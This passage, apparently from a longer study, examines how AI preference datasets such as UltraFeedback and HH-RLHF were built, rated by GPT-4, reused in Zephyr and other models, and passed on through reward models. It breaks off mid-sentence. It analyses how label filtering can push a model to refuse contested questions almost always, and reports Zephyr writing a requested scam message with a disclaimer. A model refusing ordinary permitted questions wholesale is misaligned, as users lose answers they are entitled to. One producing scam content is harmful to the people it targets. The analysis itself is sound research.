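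Each answering model also received a short instruction about how to behave. The researchers wrote one instruction for each quality they cared about and had GPT-4 write ten more like it. In their own instruction for helpfulness, they asked for content that is "positive, interesting, engaging, educational, and helpful". Some of the candidate answers were therefore cheerful before GPT-4 rated anything, because the researchers had asked for that tone.

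This produced nearly 256,000 answers. They average 305 tokens by the team's count, about three times the length of the answers in the helpful half of HH-RLHF.

### What the rubric rewards

GPT-4 rated every answer in two ways. It scored each of a prompt's four answers from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a written reason for each score. UltraFeedback presented the four answers together so that GPT-4 would hold them to the same standard. In a separate step, GPT-4 read each answer alone, wrote a critique in the role of a teacher and gave an overall score from 1 to 10.

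The researchers described what an answer had to do to earn each score on the four separate ratings. Argilla's *ultrafeedback*, a page of software documentation from a data annotation company, reproduces the four scales. On helpfulness, an accurate answer that "meets the task's requirements" earns a 3. A 4 requires an "extensive" answer, and a 5 requires an "in-depth" answer with "profound insights and comprehensive information". A correct one-sentence answer can hardly score above the middle of the scale, so the researchers were instructing GPT-4 to favour long answers, which it may do anyway.

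The honesty scale is mostly about confidence. A correct and confident answer gets a 5, a correct but hesitant one gets a 4, and one that says "I don't know" or declines gets a 3. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open models, includes an adapted version of the scale with the same grade for declining. The scale works well enough for questions of fact, where a model that knows the answer should give it, but less well for "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" GPT-4 is supposed to check whether an answer matches the "ground truth", which this question doesn't have, and the scale counts refusal as a sign of uncertainty. A refusal to take a side would probably get a 3, while an argument for continued immigration could get a 5 if GPT-4 considered it correct.

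The instruction-following scale also favors answers over refusals, since a 5 requires an answer that "meets all requirements" and a refusal doesn't do what the user asked. The researchers were probably thinking about models that dodge ordinary questions, not about politics, but their wording can still favor political answers that take a side. GPT-4 could also rate a refusal as accurate and confident if it describes both camps. GPT-4 alone judges whether an argument about immigration is correct.

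Harmlessness is not among the four scores. Clear, accurate instructions for breaking into a neighbour's house could earn full marks on all of them. The critique prompt is even narrower, since under it GPT-4 "should not introduce new requirements that are not mentioned in the instructions". Read literally, this rules out objections to the request itself. GPT-4 may have marked down harmful answers anyway, because OpenAI had trained it to avoid giving them. Any such penalties would come from OpenAI's choices rather than the rubric.

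### From twenty scores to one pair

Each prompt now has four answers with five scores each, but DPO needs one chosen and one rejected answer, so somebody has to decide how to use the scores to pick the pair.

Cui and colleagues print an example in which a user asks for the consensus on the best time to take vitamin D. Falcon 40B replied in under 50 words, and GPT-4 gave it a 3 for instruction-following because it lacked detail. GPT-4 gave its own answer, which was about 100 words long, a 4 for much the same reason. Llama 2 70B wrote about 250 words with a numbered list, UltraLM 13B wrote more than 150, and both got a 5. The paper gives only these instruction-following scores, so every other number in the table is hypothetical:

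| Answer by | Instruction-following (real) | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Average of the four | Overall score, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 40B | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.50 | 6 |
| GPT-4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4.25 | 7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.75 | 7 |
| UltraLM 13B | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 8 |

A developer who averages the four ratings will choose Llama 2's answer, one who uses the overall score will choose UltraLM's, and one who cares only about truthfulness and honesty will choose GPT-4's. Taking a plain average is also an implicit value judgment, because it lets an extra point for thoroughness make up for a lost point for truthfulness.

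In the most widely used version of the data, the rejected answer is picked at random from the other three. Suppose the developer has averaged the ratings and GPT-4's answer is picked. Both answers in the pair recommend mornings, a meal with healthy fats and talking to a doctor. The chosen one greets the user, has a numbered list and is more than twice as long. The two answers express almost the same values, so a model would mainly learn from the pair to write more. DPO also doesn't use the rating margin, so this pair's narrow margin of 0.5 points wouldn't reduce its weight relative to a pair with Falcon's answer, where the margin is 1.25.

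### Zephyr

UltraFeedback became popular through Zephyr, a small model from Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) tried to turn a pretrained model into a good assistant without any human labelling. They trained Mistral 7B to imitate about 200,000 UltraChat dialogues written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, then ran DPO on pairs made from UltraFeedback.

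Hugging Face's researchers had first tried a much larger set of UltraChat dialogues. The resulting model often began its answers with phrases like "I don't have personal experiences", even when someone asked how to clean a car, so they filtered out such responses. How Zephyr talks about itself therefore depends partly on this filtering, which they did before training it on GPT-4's preferences.

Training runs typically took two to four hours on 16 graphics processors. Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions whose answers GPT-4 marks out of 10. Llama 2 Chat 70B, a model ten times as large that Meta had trained with a lot of human feedback, scored 6.86. This result was attractive to developers who could not afford human raters.

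Much of the improvement seems to come from GPT-4's comparisons rather than from the answers. In a shorter set of experiments, the model scored 6.64 after imitating UltraChat. One pass of DPO on UltraFeedback raised this to 7.00, but imitating UltraFeedback's best answers instead lowered it to 6.19. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, the DPO pass barely raised the win rate, from 85.65% to 86.07%.

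GPT-4 supplied the preferences used to train Zephyr and then graded Zephyr's answers. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 is known to favour models that have learned from it, as well as long answers that may be wrong. Some of Zephyr's lead over Llama 2 Chat may reflect these biases rather than better answers.

Hugging Face's team also left safety out of the project. They show a few hand-picked answers from before and after DPO. When a user asked for a scam text message, the model wrote one both times, but after DPO it added a disclaimer that the message was for educational purposes. When a user asked for a roast, the earlier model insulted their cooking and the later one offered "constructive criticism". These examples can't establish how often such changes occur, but they fit a rubric that rewards helpfulness and doesn't score harm, since the model became more polite but still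 didn't refuse.

Hugging Face published its preference pairs, about 61,100 of them for training according to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026). Other developers adopted both the data and the recipe. The Allen Institute for AI copied Zephyr's training settings directly when it used DPO on Tulu 2, a 70-billion-parameter model, according to *RLHF progress*, a post in the Interconnects newsletter.

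### The fault in the overall scores

The Zephyr paper reports that the chosen answer was the one with the highest mean score. Argilla says Hugging Face instead used the overall score from the critiques. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* (2025) also describes the published pairs as based on the overall score. Argilla is probably right, since its staff inspected the pairs and discussed them with Hugging Face's team.

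The distinction matters because some of the overall scores were wrong. When Argilla's staff sorted the chosen answers by score and read the ones at the top, they found some with a perfect 10 next to a critique that strongly criticized the answer. They soon found hundreds of these and later put the number of problem cases at about 2,000. They reported the error to UltraFeedback's makers and to Hugging Face.

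While working on a fix, Argilla made a new set of pairs from the average of the four ratings and used it to train a model called Notus. Argilla's *Model Card for Notus 7B v1* reports that Hugging Face's team ran an extra experiment to validate this approach.

The new pairs had a different chosen answer for about half of the prompts. The error can explain only a small part of that, because 2,000 cases are about 3% of the prompts. Most of the changes must come from the difference between the two ways of getting ratings from GPT-4 and from how each method broke ties. Two unrelated rankings of four answers would agree on the winner a quarter of the time, so agreement on half is low for one judge that rated the same answers twice.

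Notus started from the same fine-tuned model as Zephyr and followed the same recipe, so the only intended difference was the preference pairs, half of which had a different winner. The two models still performed almost equally well. Notus scored 7.30 on MT-Bench, against Zephyr's 7.34, and won 91.42% of its AlpacaEval comparisons, against 90.60%. Cui and colleagues had found a similarly small difference between two reward models trained on a mix of UltraFeedback and human-labelled data. The one trained with averaged ratings predicted human preferences correctly 71.0% of the time, and the one trained with overall scores did so 69.9% of the time.

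One explanation is that the old and new winners were about equally good. Another is that the benchmarks don't measure what changed. MT-Bench and AlpacaEval aren't designed to measure a model's stance on immigration, for example, so Zephyr and Notus could differ on it without anyone having noticed. Argilla did not settle which kind of score would work better after the repair.

### Does GPT-4 judge as people do?

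Cui and colleagues had three students compare 400 pairs of answers, a quarter of them from UltraFeedback and the rest from three test sets. The students could also call a tie, so random choices would agree a third of the time. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time on average, and with the students' majority verdict 68.6% of the time. Any two students agreed with each other between 54.7% and 58.1% of the time.

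By this measure, GPT-4 is a fairly typical rater, at least among students judging mostly ordinary chat. The experiment doesn't show whether GPT-4 would also agree with the students about abortion, or with people who never attended university.

The averages also hide large differences between GPT-4's judgments and people's. The team compared its own model, trained with UltraFeedback, against older OpenAI models on three sets of questions. On the questions from UltraChat, the model won 61.0% of the comparisons with GPT-4 as the judge and 46.3% with people as the judges. On those from Evol-Instruct, it won 57.1% with GPT-4 and 68.1% with people. These differences ran in opposite directions and mostly cancelled out, so the averages across all three sets were close, at 67.3% with GPT-4 and 64.3% with people.

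*Helpful or Safe?*, a 2026 conference paper, used other models to re-score 500 random pairs from the chosen-and-rejected version of UltraFeedback. A general-purpose reward model not trained on UltraFeedback scored the chosen answer higher in 73.0% of pairs, and another general-purpose model did so in 74.6%. A model trained to recognise safe answers scored the chosen answer higher in only 45.2% of pairs, slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

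The paper interprets this as evidence that the labels put helpfulness ahead of safety. That may be true where the two conflict, but the result is only barely statistically significant (p = 0.033). Many of the prompts also have nothing to do with safety, and a safety score for two answers about Python code may well depend on something irrelevant, such as their length. A more cautious conclusion is that the labels carry very little information about which answer is safer, as one would expect from a rubric that didn't cover safety.

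### Preference leakage

Cui and colleagues warn that language models used as raters can favour answers of a certain length or style, or in a certain position. Any length bias in GPT-4 itself is hard to measure in UltraFeedback, because the rubric would require even an unbiased rater to reward "extensive" answers. A bias towards its own kind of writing is easier to isolate. In the vitamin D example, GPT-4 rated its own answer below two others, so any such bias is not strong enough to put its own answer first every time.

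In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4's judgements with human ones on pairs of answers in which one came from a model related to GPT-4 through its training data, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. GPT-4 wrongly preferred the related model's answer more often than it wrongly preferred the other one, by 17.8 percentage points. Versions of Vicuna and Alpaca wrote some of the answers in UltraFeedback, so its labels may favour them somewhat more than human labels would.

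The main experiment tests whether a judge also favours models trained on its writing. Li and colleagues gave the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They trained separate copies of a small pretrained model, the "students", to imitate each large model's answers. They then compared the students with each other on two benchmarks, with the three large models as judges.

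Their score compares how a judge and its rival treat the same student. Let $W_{ii}$ be the win rate that judge $i$ gives its own student, and $W_{ij}$ the win rate that the rival judge $j$ gives that student. The judge's bias is

$$b_i=\frac{W_{ii}-\bar W_i}{\bar W_i},\qquad \bar W_i=\frac{W_{ii}+W_{ij}}{2},$$

and the preference leakage score is the average of the two judges' biases. If each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins and the rival's student 40%, both biases are (60 − 50)/50, so the score is 20%. If the judges agree completely, it is zero.

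| Pair of models, each both teacher and judge | Mistral 7B as student | Qwen 2.5 14B as student |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The bias is large whenever Gemini is involved and close to zero otherwise, so the results don't show that every judge favours its own students. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 may write in similar ways or rate similar answers highly, which would explain why each shows little bias towards its own student over the other's.

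In these runs the large models wrote the answers that the students imitated, whereas in UltraFeedback GPT-4 mostly picks between answers by other models. Li and colleagues tested this arrangement too. They trained Mistral 7B on human-written answers, sampled two answers from it to each UltraFeedback prompt, had GPT-4o or Gemini choose the better one, and trained the model on those choices with DPO. The leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for imitation. If both judges were equally biased, a score of 5.2% would mean that each gave its own student 52.6% of the wins and the other judge's student 47.4%.

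A judge model that only supplies labels thus seems to pass on far less of its taste than one that writes the answers. The comparison covers one student model and one pair of judges, and the two kinds of run also started from different points, so the exact ratio may not hold elsewhere. A smaller effect from labels makes sense, though, because a label records only a choice between two answers, while an answer to imitate contains hundreds of words in the teacher's own style.

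Much of what leaks is superficial style and formatting. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the students' answers to remove their style without changing their meaning, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting instead lowered it to 9.8%. The 17.5% starting figure is lower than the one given earlier because a newer Gemini model had to serve as judge. The judges also did little or no better than guessing at recognising their own students' answers, so deliberate favouritism is an unlikely explanation.

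The leakage was smallest for mathematics questions and larger for subjective ones such as writing tasks. It was also larger when judges cited fairness as the reason for their choice than when they cited completeness. Questions about values are subjective too, so a judge's influence on them could be larger than average. The experiment did not measure whether the students' moral or political views changed.

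### Who decided what

The rubric writers chose to grade thoroughness above brevity, give declining to answer a middling grade for honesty, and not grade harm at all. The experiments so far don't show how much these choices matter, because none had GPT-4 rate the same answers under a different rubric. That test would be useful, since changing a line of instructions is much easier than replacing the rater. The researchers' decisions also affect more than their own labels, because later projects have adapted the rubric or, like *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), built new data on the same prompts.

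OpenAI's influence is greatest where the rubric is vague, for example on what counts as a correct answer about immigration. OpenAI trained GPT-4 with human feedback, so human raters helped shape the judgments that GPT-4 passed on. They could not have known that their work would help grade answers for other companies' models. It is unclear how much of GPT-4's judgment comes from them and how much from pretraining on text by millions of other people.

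As in any preference dataset, the rater could choose only among the candidate answers, so GPT-4 was limited to what the 17 models produced. Developers had already trained some of these models on other people's preferences. Cui and colleagues found that Llama 2 Chat models scored relatively high on honesty, and attributed this to Meta's training on human feedback. Meta's raters may therefore have helped shape answers that GPT-4 then rewarded.

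The quality of the answering models seems to have surprisingly little effect on the trained model's general performance. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) found UltraFeedback the best of the preference datasets it tested, then compared subsets with answers only from the highest-scoring, middle-scoring or lowest-scoring models. Models trained on the three subsets performed about equally well overall. But in the experiment on the Olmo 3 pairs, the contrast between two answering models was enough to pass on a habit of caving in to users.

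The people who turned GPT-4's scores into preference pairs had the least visible role. Hugging Face chose the best answer to each prompt using one GPT-4 score, Argilla used the average of four others, and the two methods picked different answers for roughly half the prompts. Both companies were trying to build a better chatbot, and neither presented its choice of method as a moral one. But a developer who downloads ready-made pairs gets that choice along with GPT-4's opinions, and can't tell from the labels "chosen" and "rejected" that the other method might have picked a different winner.

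## How the datasets spread through derived data and reward models

Anthropic's crowdworkers and GPT-4 can be a shared source of many models' values only if many developers have trained on their labels. In 2024 Obi and colleagues counted more than 156 models trained on HH-RLHF, and Chehbouni and colleagues counted more than 200. The larger number comes from tags on Hugging Face, where people who upload a model can list its training datasets at the top of the model card, the page that describes the model. The site then links the model to those datasets.

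Two hundred models would be about one in 9,300 of those on the site, based on the 1.86 million that *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) covers. But many of those models have nothing to do with conversation, and one popular chatbot can matter more than thousands of unused models.

### What downloads and tags count

Hugging Face also shows how many times a dataset was downloaded in the previous month. Its reading list, *Awesome RLHF*, showed 78,900 downloads for HH-RLHF in May 2024. Hugging Face showed 39,100 in June 2026 and 31,900 a month later. UltraFeedback's downloads are spread over several versions. The pairs used to train Zephyr had 7,850 on Hugging Face in April 2025. A version formatted for Hugging Face's training library had 8,560 in June 2026, according to the page for ComparisonPO's *Qwen3-4B-OnlineComPO*, a small test model. These figures don't measure training runs,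 because a script may download the data every time it runs, and later counts don't include a company that saved its own copy in 2023.

Counting dataset tags on Hugging Face overstates the datasets' reach in some ways. In August 2024 one user uploaded a series of HH-RLHF reward models whose names differ only in the last number, apparently a training setting, and the site showed one or two downloads for each. A compressed copy of Zephyr, *zephyr-7b-beta-5.0bpw-exl2*, had seven downloads in a month, but its card has the same UltraFeedback tag as the original's, so it is counted as a separate model.

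Some tagged models barely learned from the data. After training on UltraFeedback, the test model *qwen3-8b-base-slic-hf-ultrafeedback-4xh200-batch-128-20260422-131855* (2026) ranked 49.45% of held-out pairs the way GPT-4 had, which is no better than chance, compared with 78.1% for Zephyr.

Tags also miss many models trained on a dataset. Developers often reformat a dataset and upload it under a new name, and the models they train then point to the copy. The automated account librarian-bot tracks models trained on one such copy of HH-RLHF in *Discussion tracking new models trained on HuggingFaceH4/hh-rlhf-h4*. Google Dataset Search finds other copies, and one user's reformatted copy of the harmless half had 1,820 downloads on Hugging Face. A single tag can also stand for several models. Hugging Face's *Olmo-HH-Helpful* is a version of Olmo 3 trained on part of the helpful half, and its folder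 holds four more models trained on halves of that data, selected by how the pairs relate to "Gender equity" and "Methodical rigor".

*What's documented in AI?* (2024) found that fewer than half of the 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022 had a model card. Those with cards drew 90.5% of downloads, though, so probably few popular models lack one. A harder problem is that people build models from other models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of downloads went to models modified at least twice from the original. Someone who fine-tunes Zephyr on recipes also gets the GPT-4 preferences it was trained on, but may list only the recipes on the card.

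Much of the reuse comes from researchers who want to test training methods on familiar data. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) includes UltraFeedback "to be consistent with prior work". Using the same pairs makes a new method easier to compare with old ones, but it also keeps a dataset in use long after anyone would choose it for its labels.

### Direct training

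OpenBMB, the group that published UltraFeedback, keeps a list called *Models Trained on Ultra Series* of 22 models trained on its "Ultra" datasets. Together they have about 1.39 million monthly downloads. TinyLlama Chat, a model with 1.1 billion parameters that was trained using the Zephyr recipe, accounts for 1.29 million of these. Zephyr is second with 56,300, and half of the models have fewer than 400. TinyLlama is small enough to be convenient for testing software, so many of its downloads probably come from automated tests and few from people who ask it about political issues such as immigration.

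The list also mixes models influenced by the dialogues with models influenced by GPT-4's ratings. Falcon 180B Chat is on it because its developers used UltraChat's dialogues for supervised fine-tuning, without using the ratings.

When a developer trains a model directly on the pairs, the model can fit the rater's verdicts very closely. Zephyr's training log shows three passes through UltraFeedback. By the end, the DPO loss on the training pairs was 0.0054, which corresponds to a probability of about 99.5% for GPT-4's verdict on a typical pair. On held-out pairs, Zephyr already agreed with GPT-4 73% of the time after the first 100 of some 5,800 steps, and the rate stayed around 80% from the end of the first pass onwards. Zephyr therefore learned most of what carried over to new prompts early, and the later passes probably did more to memorise individual verdicts.

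### Mixtures

Developers who want more variety merge several datasets. Some of the prompts in Tulu 3's preference mixture came from UltraFeedback, but the Allen Institute for AI collected new answers and had GPT-4o rate them with the adapted rubric. Another mixture, known as ORPO after a training method, still contains GPT-4's original judgments because about half of its 44,000 pairs come from Argilla's cleaned version of UltraFeedback.

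Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, compared both mixtures with UltraFeedback itself and two other open datasets. HelpSteer contains answers that people rated for helpfulness, and Code-Preference-Pairs contains only programming tasks. The researchers gave two pretrained models the same supervised fine-tuning, then ran DPO with each dataset under identical settings. The scores are averages over 14 tests:

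| Preference data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.09 | 56.55 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.16 | 58.11 |
| HelpSteer | 50.44 | 57.02 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.39 | 58.39 |
| ORPO | 52.09 | 58.52 |
| Tulu 3 mixture | 53.96 | 59.56 |

The tests cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, programming and instruction-following. They help explain why a developer in 2025 might choose the Tulu 3 mixture over plain UltraFeedback, but they don't measure how a model handles political questions. Two of the five datasets contain UltraFeedback material, so the five are not fully separate.

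Djuhera and colleagues then built a new mixture, UltraMix, from all five datasets. It is 30% smaller than the Tulu 3 mixture and beats it on key benchmarks. To choose the pairs, they used Llama 3.3 70B to grade the prompts and the reward model FsfairX to score the answers, so UltraMix contains other raters' preferences filtered by these two models' judgments.

### Checking labels with a reward model

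The reward model FsfairX scored the chosen answer higher in only 70–80% of pairs in the Tulu 3 mixture, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer. Djuhera and colleagues describe the remaining pairs as misaligned and found that these pairs hurt performance. They call FsfairX an independent check, and a second reward model gave similar results.

The check is not fully independent for some of the datasets. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) lists UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and HH-RLHF among FsfairX's training data, so FsfairX had probably trained on many of the UltraFeedback pairs that it later confirmed or rejected. That should raise agreement, and a judge that had not trained on those pairs might confirm fewer labels. The difference is probably small, because in *Helpful or Safe?* a reward model trained without UltraFeedback agreed with 73.0% of a sample of UltraFeedback's labels, which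 is within the same range.

It is also unclear whether 70–80% agreement is low. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their own crowdworkers on about 63% of pairs. Some disagreements with FsfairX must be mistakes by the original rater, some must be mistakes by FsfairX, and many pairs contain two answers of nearly equal quality. On questions about values, the rater and FsfairX may differ without either being wrong.

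A filter meant to remove errors can then turn a slim majority among raters into near-unanimity in a model's responses, without changing any labels. Suppose 100 pairs each contain a refusal and a compliance on immigration, and the raters favoured refusal in 57 of them. In the earlier worked example, a majority of this size raised a model's refusal rate from 10% to 69%. Now suppose a reward model that shares the majority's preference removes half of the other 43 pairs as noise. The split becomes 57 to about 21, the reward gap rises from about 0.3 to about 1.0, and the same model refuses more than 99.9% of the time. Real training stops before it reaches that point, but the refusal rate moves in the same direction.

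Djuhera and colleagues did not measure whether this happened in UltraMix. About half of the prompts in UltraFeedback and HelpSteer ask for information, as does a somewhat smaller share in the two mixtures, so the effect on contested topics may involve few pairs.

### Reward models that label new data

Once trained, a reward model can label any number of new answers at almost no cost. PairRM, a small model that compares two answers at a time, was trained on six preference datasets, including HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* sampled two answers to each UltraFeedback prompt from its own model and used PairRM to pick the better one. It also relabeled the original pairs with PairRM so that the same model rated the old and new data. This removed GPT-4's judgments from the data, except for whatever PairRM had learned from them.

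ArmoRM, a more elaborate case, scores an answer on 19 scales and combines the scores with weights that depend on the prompt. Five of the scales predict UltraFeedback's four separate ratings and its overall score. ArmoRM also started from the weights of FsfairX, so its training traces back to Anthropic's crowdworkers too. In 2024, Meng, Xia and Chen developed SimPO, a variant of DPO. They sampled five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt from Llama 3 8B Instruct and trained on the ones that ArmoRM ranked best and worst.

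A worker who compared two answers for Anthropic in 2021 therefore has a traceable connection to a Llama model trained three years later. How much of the worker's judgment survived the trip is another matter. If a reward model matches its rater on a share $a$ of pairs, each later model in the chain matches the one before it at the same rate, and all the errors are independent, then the last of $n$ models matches the original rater on a share of

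$$\frac{1+(2a-1)^n}{2}.$$

With $a=0.75$, agreement falls from 75% to 62.5% after two models and to about 56% after three, close to the 50% expected by chance.

Assuming independence understates how well some preferences carry over. Nearly all raters and reward models favor correct, thorough answers, so each step reinforces that preference. A consistent bias can also survive when individual labels are unreliable, because training averages over thousands of them. Rare or idiosyncratic judgments are the most likely to fade. If an unusual view on euthanasia affected a few dozen of GPT-4's ratings, ArmoRM would have had little chance to pick it up.

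*Helpful or Safe?* offers a small test of how closely ArmoRM reproduces GPT-4's particular preferences. ArmoRM matched GPT-4's label on only eight more of the 500 sampled pairs than the reward model trained without UltraFeedback, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Training on GPT-4's ratings does not seem to have made ArmoRM's preferences much closer to GPT-4's than those of a good general-purpose reward model. The two reward models could still differ on particular subjects, but the sample was too small and too mixed to tell.

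### The rubric as a tool

Argilla made the rubric that Cui and colleagues wrote a component of distilabel, its free software for generating training data. A developer supplies prompts and answers, picks a judge model and gets back ratings with reasons. In Argilla's sample program, three models answer each prompt and GPT-4 Turbo rates the answers. The program uses a single overall rating instead of four separate ones to save money, but developers can use the four to stay closer to the original.

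UltraFeedback can influence the sample program's output twice, through the models that write the answers and through the rubric used to rate them. The program's documentation names six models that might write the answers, and three of them (two versions of Zephyr, and Notus) are on OpenBMB's list. An answer by Notus can then be rated against other answers under the same kind of rubric that shaped Notus.

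Researchers also use the rubric to grade finished models. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) trains Qwen3 models on UltraFeedback and has GPT-4 evaluate their answers with the prompt template used to build the dataset. A model that has learned to write the long, comprehensive answers the rubric rewards should do well on such an evaluation, whether or not people would like its answers. A Stanford project treats UltraFeedback's ratings as exam results, with the 17 answering models as the students and 63,932 prompts as the questions.

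The different routes preserve different parts of the original dataset:

| Route | Example | Prompts | Answers | Rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct training | Zephyr | UltraFeedback's | UltraFeedback's | GPT-4 |
| Mixture | Tulu 3 | Partly UltraFeedback's | New | GPT-4o |
| Reward model | SimPO with ArmoRM | UltraFeedback's | New | ArmoRM |
| Rubric as a tool | distilabel | Any | Any | Any model, GPT-4 Turbo in the sample |

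GPT-4's labels reach the new model unchanged only in the table's first row, or in a mixture like ORPO that copies the pairs. The prompts seem to be reused more widely than the labels. *AIR* (2025), a study of what makes preference data work, reused every UltraFeedback prompt, and *ActiveUltraFeedback* collected new answers to them from a pool of 30 models. In the latter study, the later developers' choice of which models wrote the answers mattered a lot. Models trained with answers from the whole pool improved by an average of 0.112 on the study's benchmarks, compared with 0.017 when only the 15 largest models wrote the answers.

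Developers who reuse a dataset's prompts also inherit its choice of subjects. UltraFeedback's makers added no safety-oriented conversations, so its prompts are mostly harmless questions. Relabeling them with a more careful judge improves the labels but still gives the model few examples of refusing dangerous requests.

### The family tree of post-training datasets

In *Tracing the Roots* (April 2026), Li, Shang and colleagues mapped such connections on a larger scale. They started with 83 popular text datasets and had language models read the documentation to find which earlier datasets had gone into each one. They repeated this for the earlier datasets, going back to 2020, and human experts reviewed the doubtful cases. The resulting graph has 430 datasets and 971 links.

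The general-purpose part of the graph has 285 datasets with an average depth of 1.05, so most of its lines of descent are about one step long. Its most reused source, the FLAN collection of language tasks, also supplied some of UltraFeedback's prompts, but it has only seven direct descendants. The mathematics part is deeper, with an average depth of 2.92, and one collection of competition problems has 19 descendants. Taken at face value, this counts against the idea that most of the other datasets derive from a few general ones.

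Material can pass from one dataset to another unnoticed. Open-instruct-v1 is 46% redundant because its makers included both another dataset and a larger collection that already contained it. Caco-1.3M contains 38% of the questions from a mathematics test, which its makers never added directly but inherited from earlier datasets. A developer could also inherit preference labels without knowing it.

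But the study covers post-training data in general, and much of that is example answers to imitate rather than preference data. *OpenDataArena* (2025), a platform from the same group with its own lineage explorer, selects datasets for "direct suitability for SFT" (supervised fine-tuning). A graph made only of datasets also leaves out reward models and rubrics. If PairRM labels new answers to new prompts, the graph shows no path from the resulting dataset back to UltraFeedback, even though UltraFeedback's GPT-4 ratings helped train PairRM.

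The count of descendants is also limited because the search runs backwards from the 83 starting points. It finds a descendant of FLAN only if that descendant is one of the 83 or one of their ancestors, so hundreds of obscure copies could exist without being counted. This approach is sensible for measuring influence on widely used data, and it avoids the inflation that makes tags hard to interpret, but it means the count of seven is a minimum.

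### What recent open models disclose

The most widely used models might have learned from entirely different data. Most frontier developers do not disclose their preference pairs, as Djuhera and colleagues note. But companies that release a model's weights usually publish a report on its training, and several reports from 2025 and early 2026 include at least some information about preference data.

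Hugging Face's SmolLM3, a small model from July 2025, is the clearest case of reuse. Its developers used the Tulu 3 mixture for ordinary answers. For answers with step-by-step reasoning, they made new pairs in which Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answer and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected one. Olmo 3 uses the same two Qwen models and new GPT-4.1 labels made under the updated rubric, so UltraFeedback influenced it mostly through the procedure. The Allen Institute also released the model as it stood right after this stage, under the name *Olmo 3 32B Think DPO*, so outsiders can measure what the preferences changed.

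Moonshot AI's report on Kimi K2, a very large model from July 2025, describes a less direct use of preference data, which is to train the model to judge its own answers. Moonshot first trained Kimi as a judge on a mixture of open-source and in-house preference datasets, then had it assess its answers against written criteria during reinforcement learning. The report does not name the open-source datasets. HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback are obvious candidates, but that is a guess. Even if both were included, later training could have changed how Kimi judges.

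Alibaba is similarly vague about Qwen. For Qwen 2.5, it drew the reward model's prompts from public data and its own collection, took the answers from Qwen models, and had people and automated systems label them. The public prompts may have shaped which subjects came up, but the labels appear to be Alibaba's. For Qwen3, Alibaba reports training a reward model on human preference data but doesn't say whose preferences.

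DeepSeek made its own labels for R1, its reasoning model from January 2025. It had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare each pair of answers four times with their order shuffled, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear enough winner. It trained a separate reward model for safety on 106,000 prompts with answers marked safe or unsafe under its guidelines. The French company Mistral trained its reasoning model Magistral on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers, which need no preference labels. For its later Ministral 3 models, Mistral had a reward model rank pairs of each model's own answers, but it gives few details about how that reward model was trained.

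The original labels in HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback seem to have most directly influenced research models and small open chatbots from 2023 and 2024. The larger models from 2025 mostly learned from their own companies' labels or from sources that outsiders can't check. SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 share a newer source, since both learned to prefer the answers of Qwen3 32B, whose own preferences come partly from human labels that Alibaba has not published.

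## Whether widely used preference datasets agree with one another

Many developers train on several preference datasets. If the raters for those datasets all had the same preferences, it would hardly matter which datasets a developer picked, and a model trained on a mixture could still reflect something close to one set of values. Comparing a dataset's labels with the scores of a reward model such as FsfairX shows how often the two disagree, but not what the disagreements are about.

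Movva and colleagues examined what the disagreements were about in seven datasets. Three are HH-RLHF, the Tulu 3 mixture, and PKU-SafeRLHF, which labels helpfulness and safety separately. Two more are PRISM and Community Alignment, whose raters held conversations about values. The sixth comes from LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The seventh pairs Reddit comments on the same post and treats the one with more upvotes as preferred. UltraFeedback is not among the seven, though some of its prompts are in the Tulu 3 mixture. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems, because correctness would probably decide most of those labels.

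### From pairs of answers to named preferences

A dataset can measure a preference if the two answers in its pairs consistently differ in some respect, such as whether they use bullet points. Raters express that preference if the difference predicts which answer they choose. Movva and colleagues look for both kinds in four steps:

1. An embedding model from OpenAI turns each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers that reflects its meaning. Subtracting one list from the other gives a record of how the two answers differ, in a form no person can read.
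2. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, using about four for any given pair. Having so few to work with pushes it towards features with a specific meaning. A feature's sign shows which answer has more of it.
3. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the difference in words, such as "refuses user's request". A smaller model applies that description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop the feature if the results don't match its values. On average, about 20 of the 32 survive.
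4. A regression estimates how each remaining feature relates to the labels.

The regression has the form

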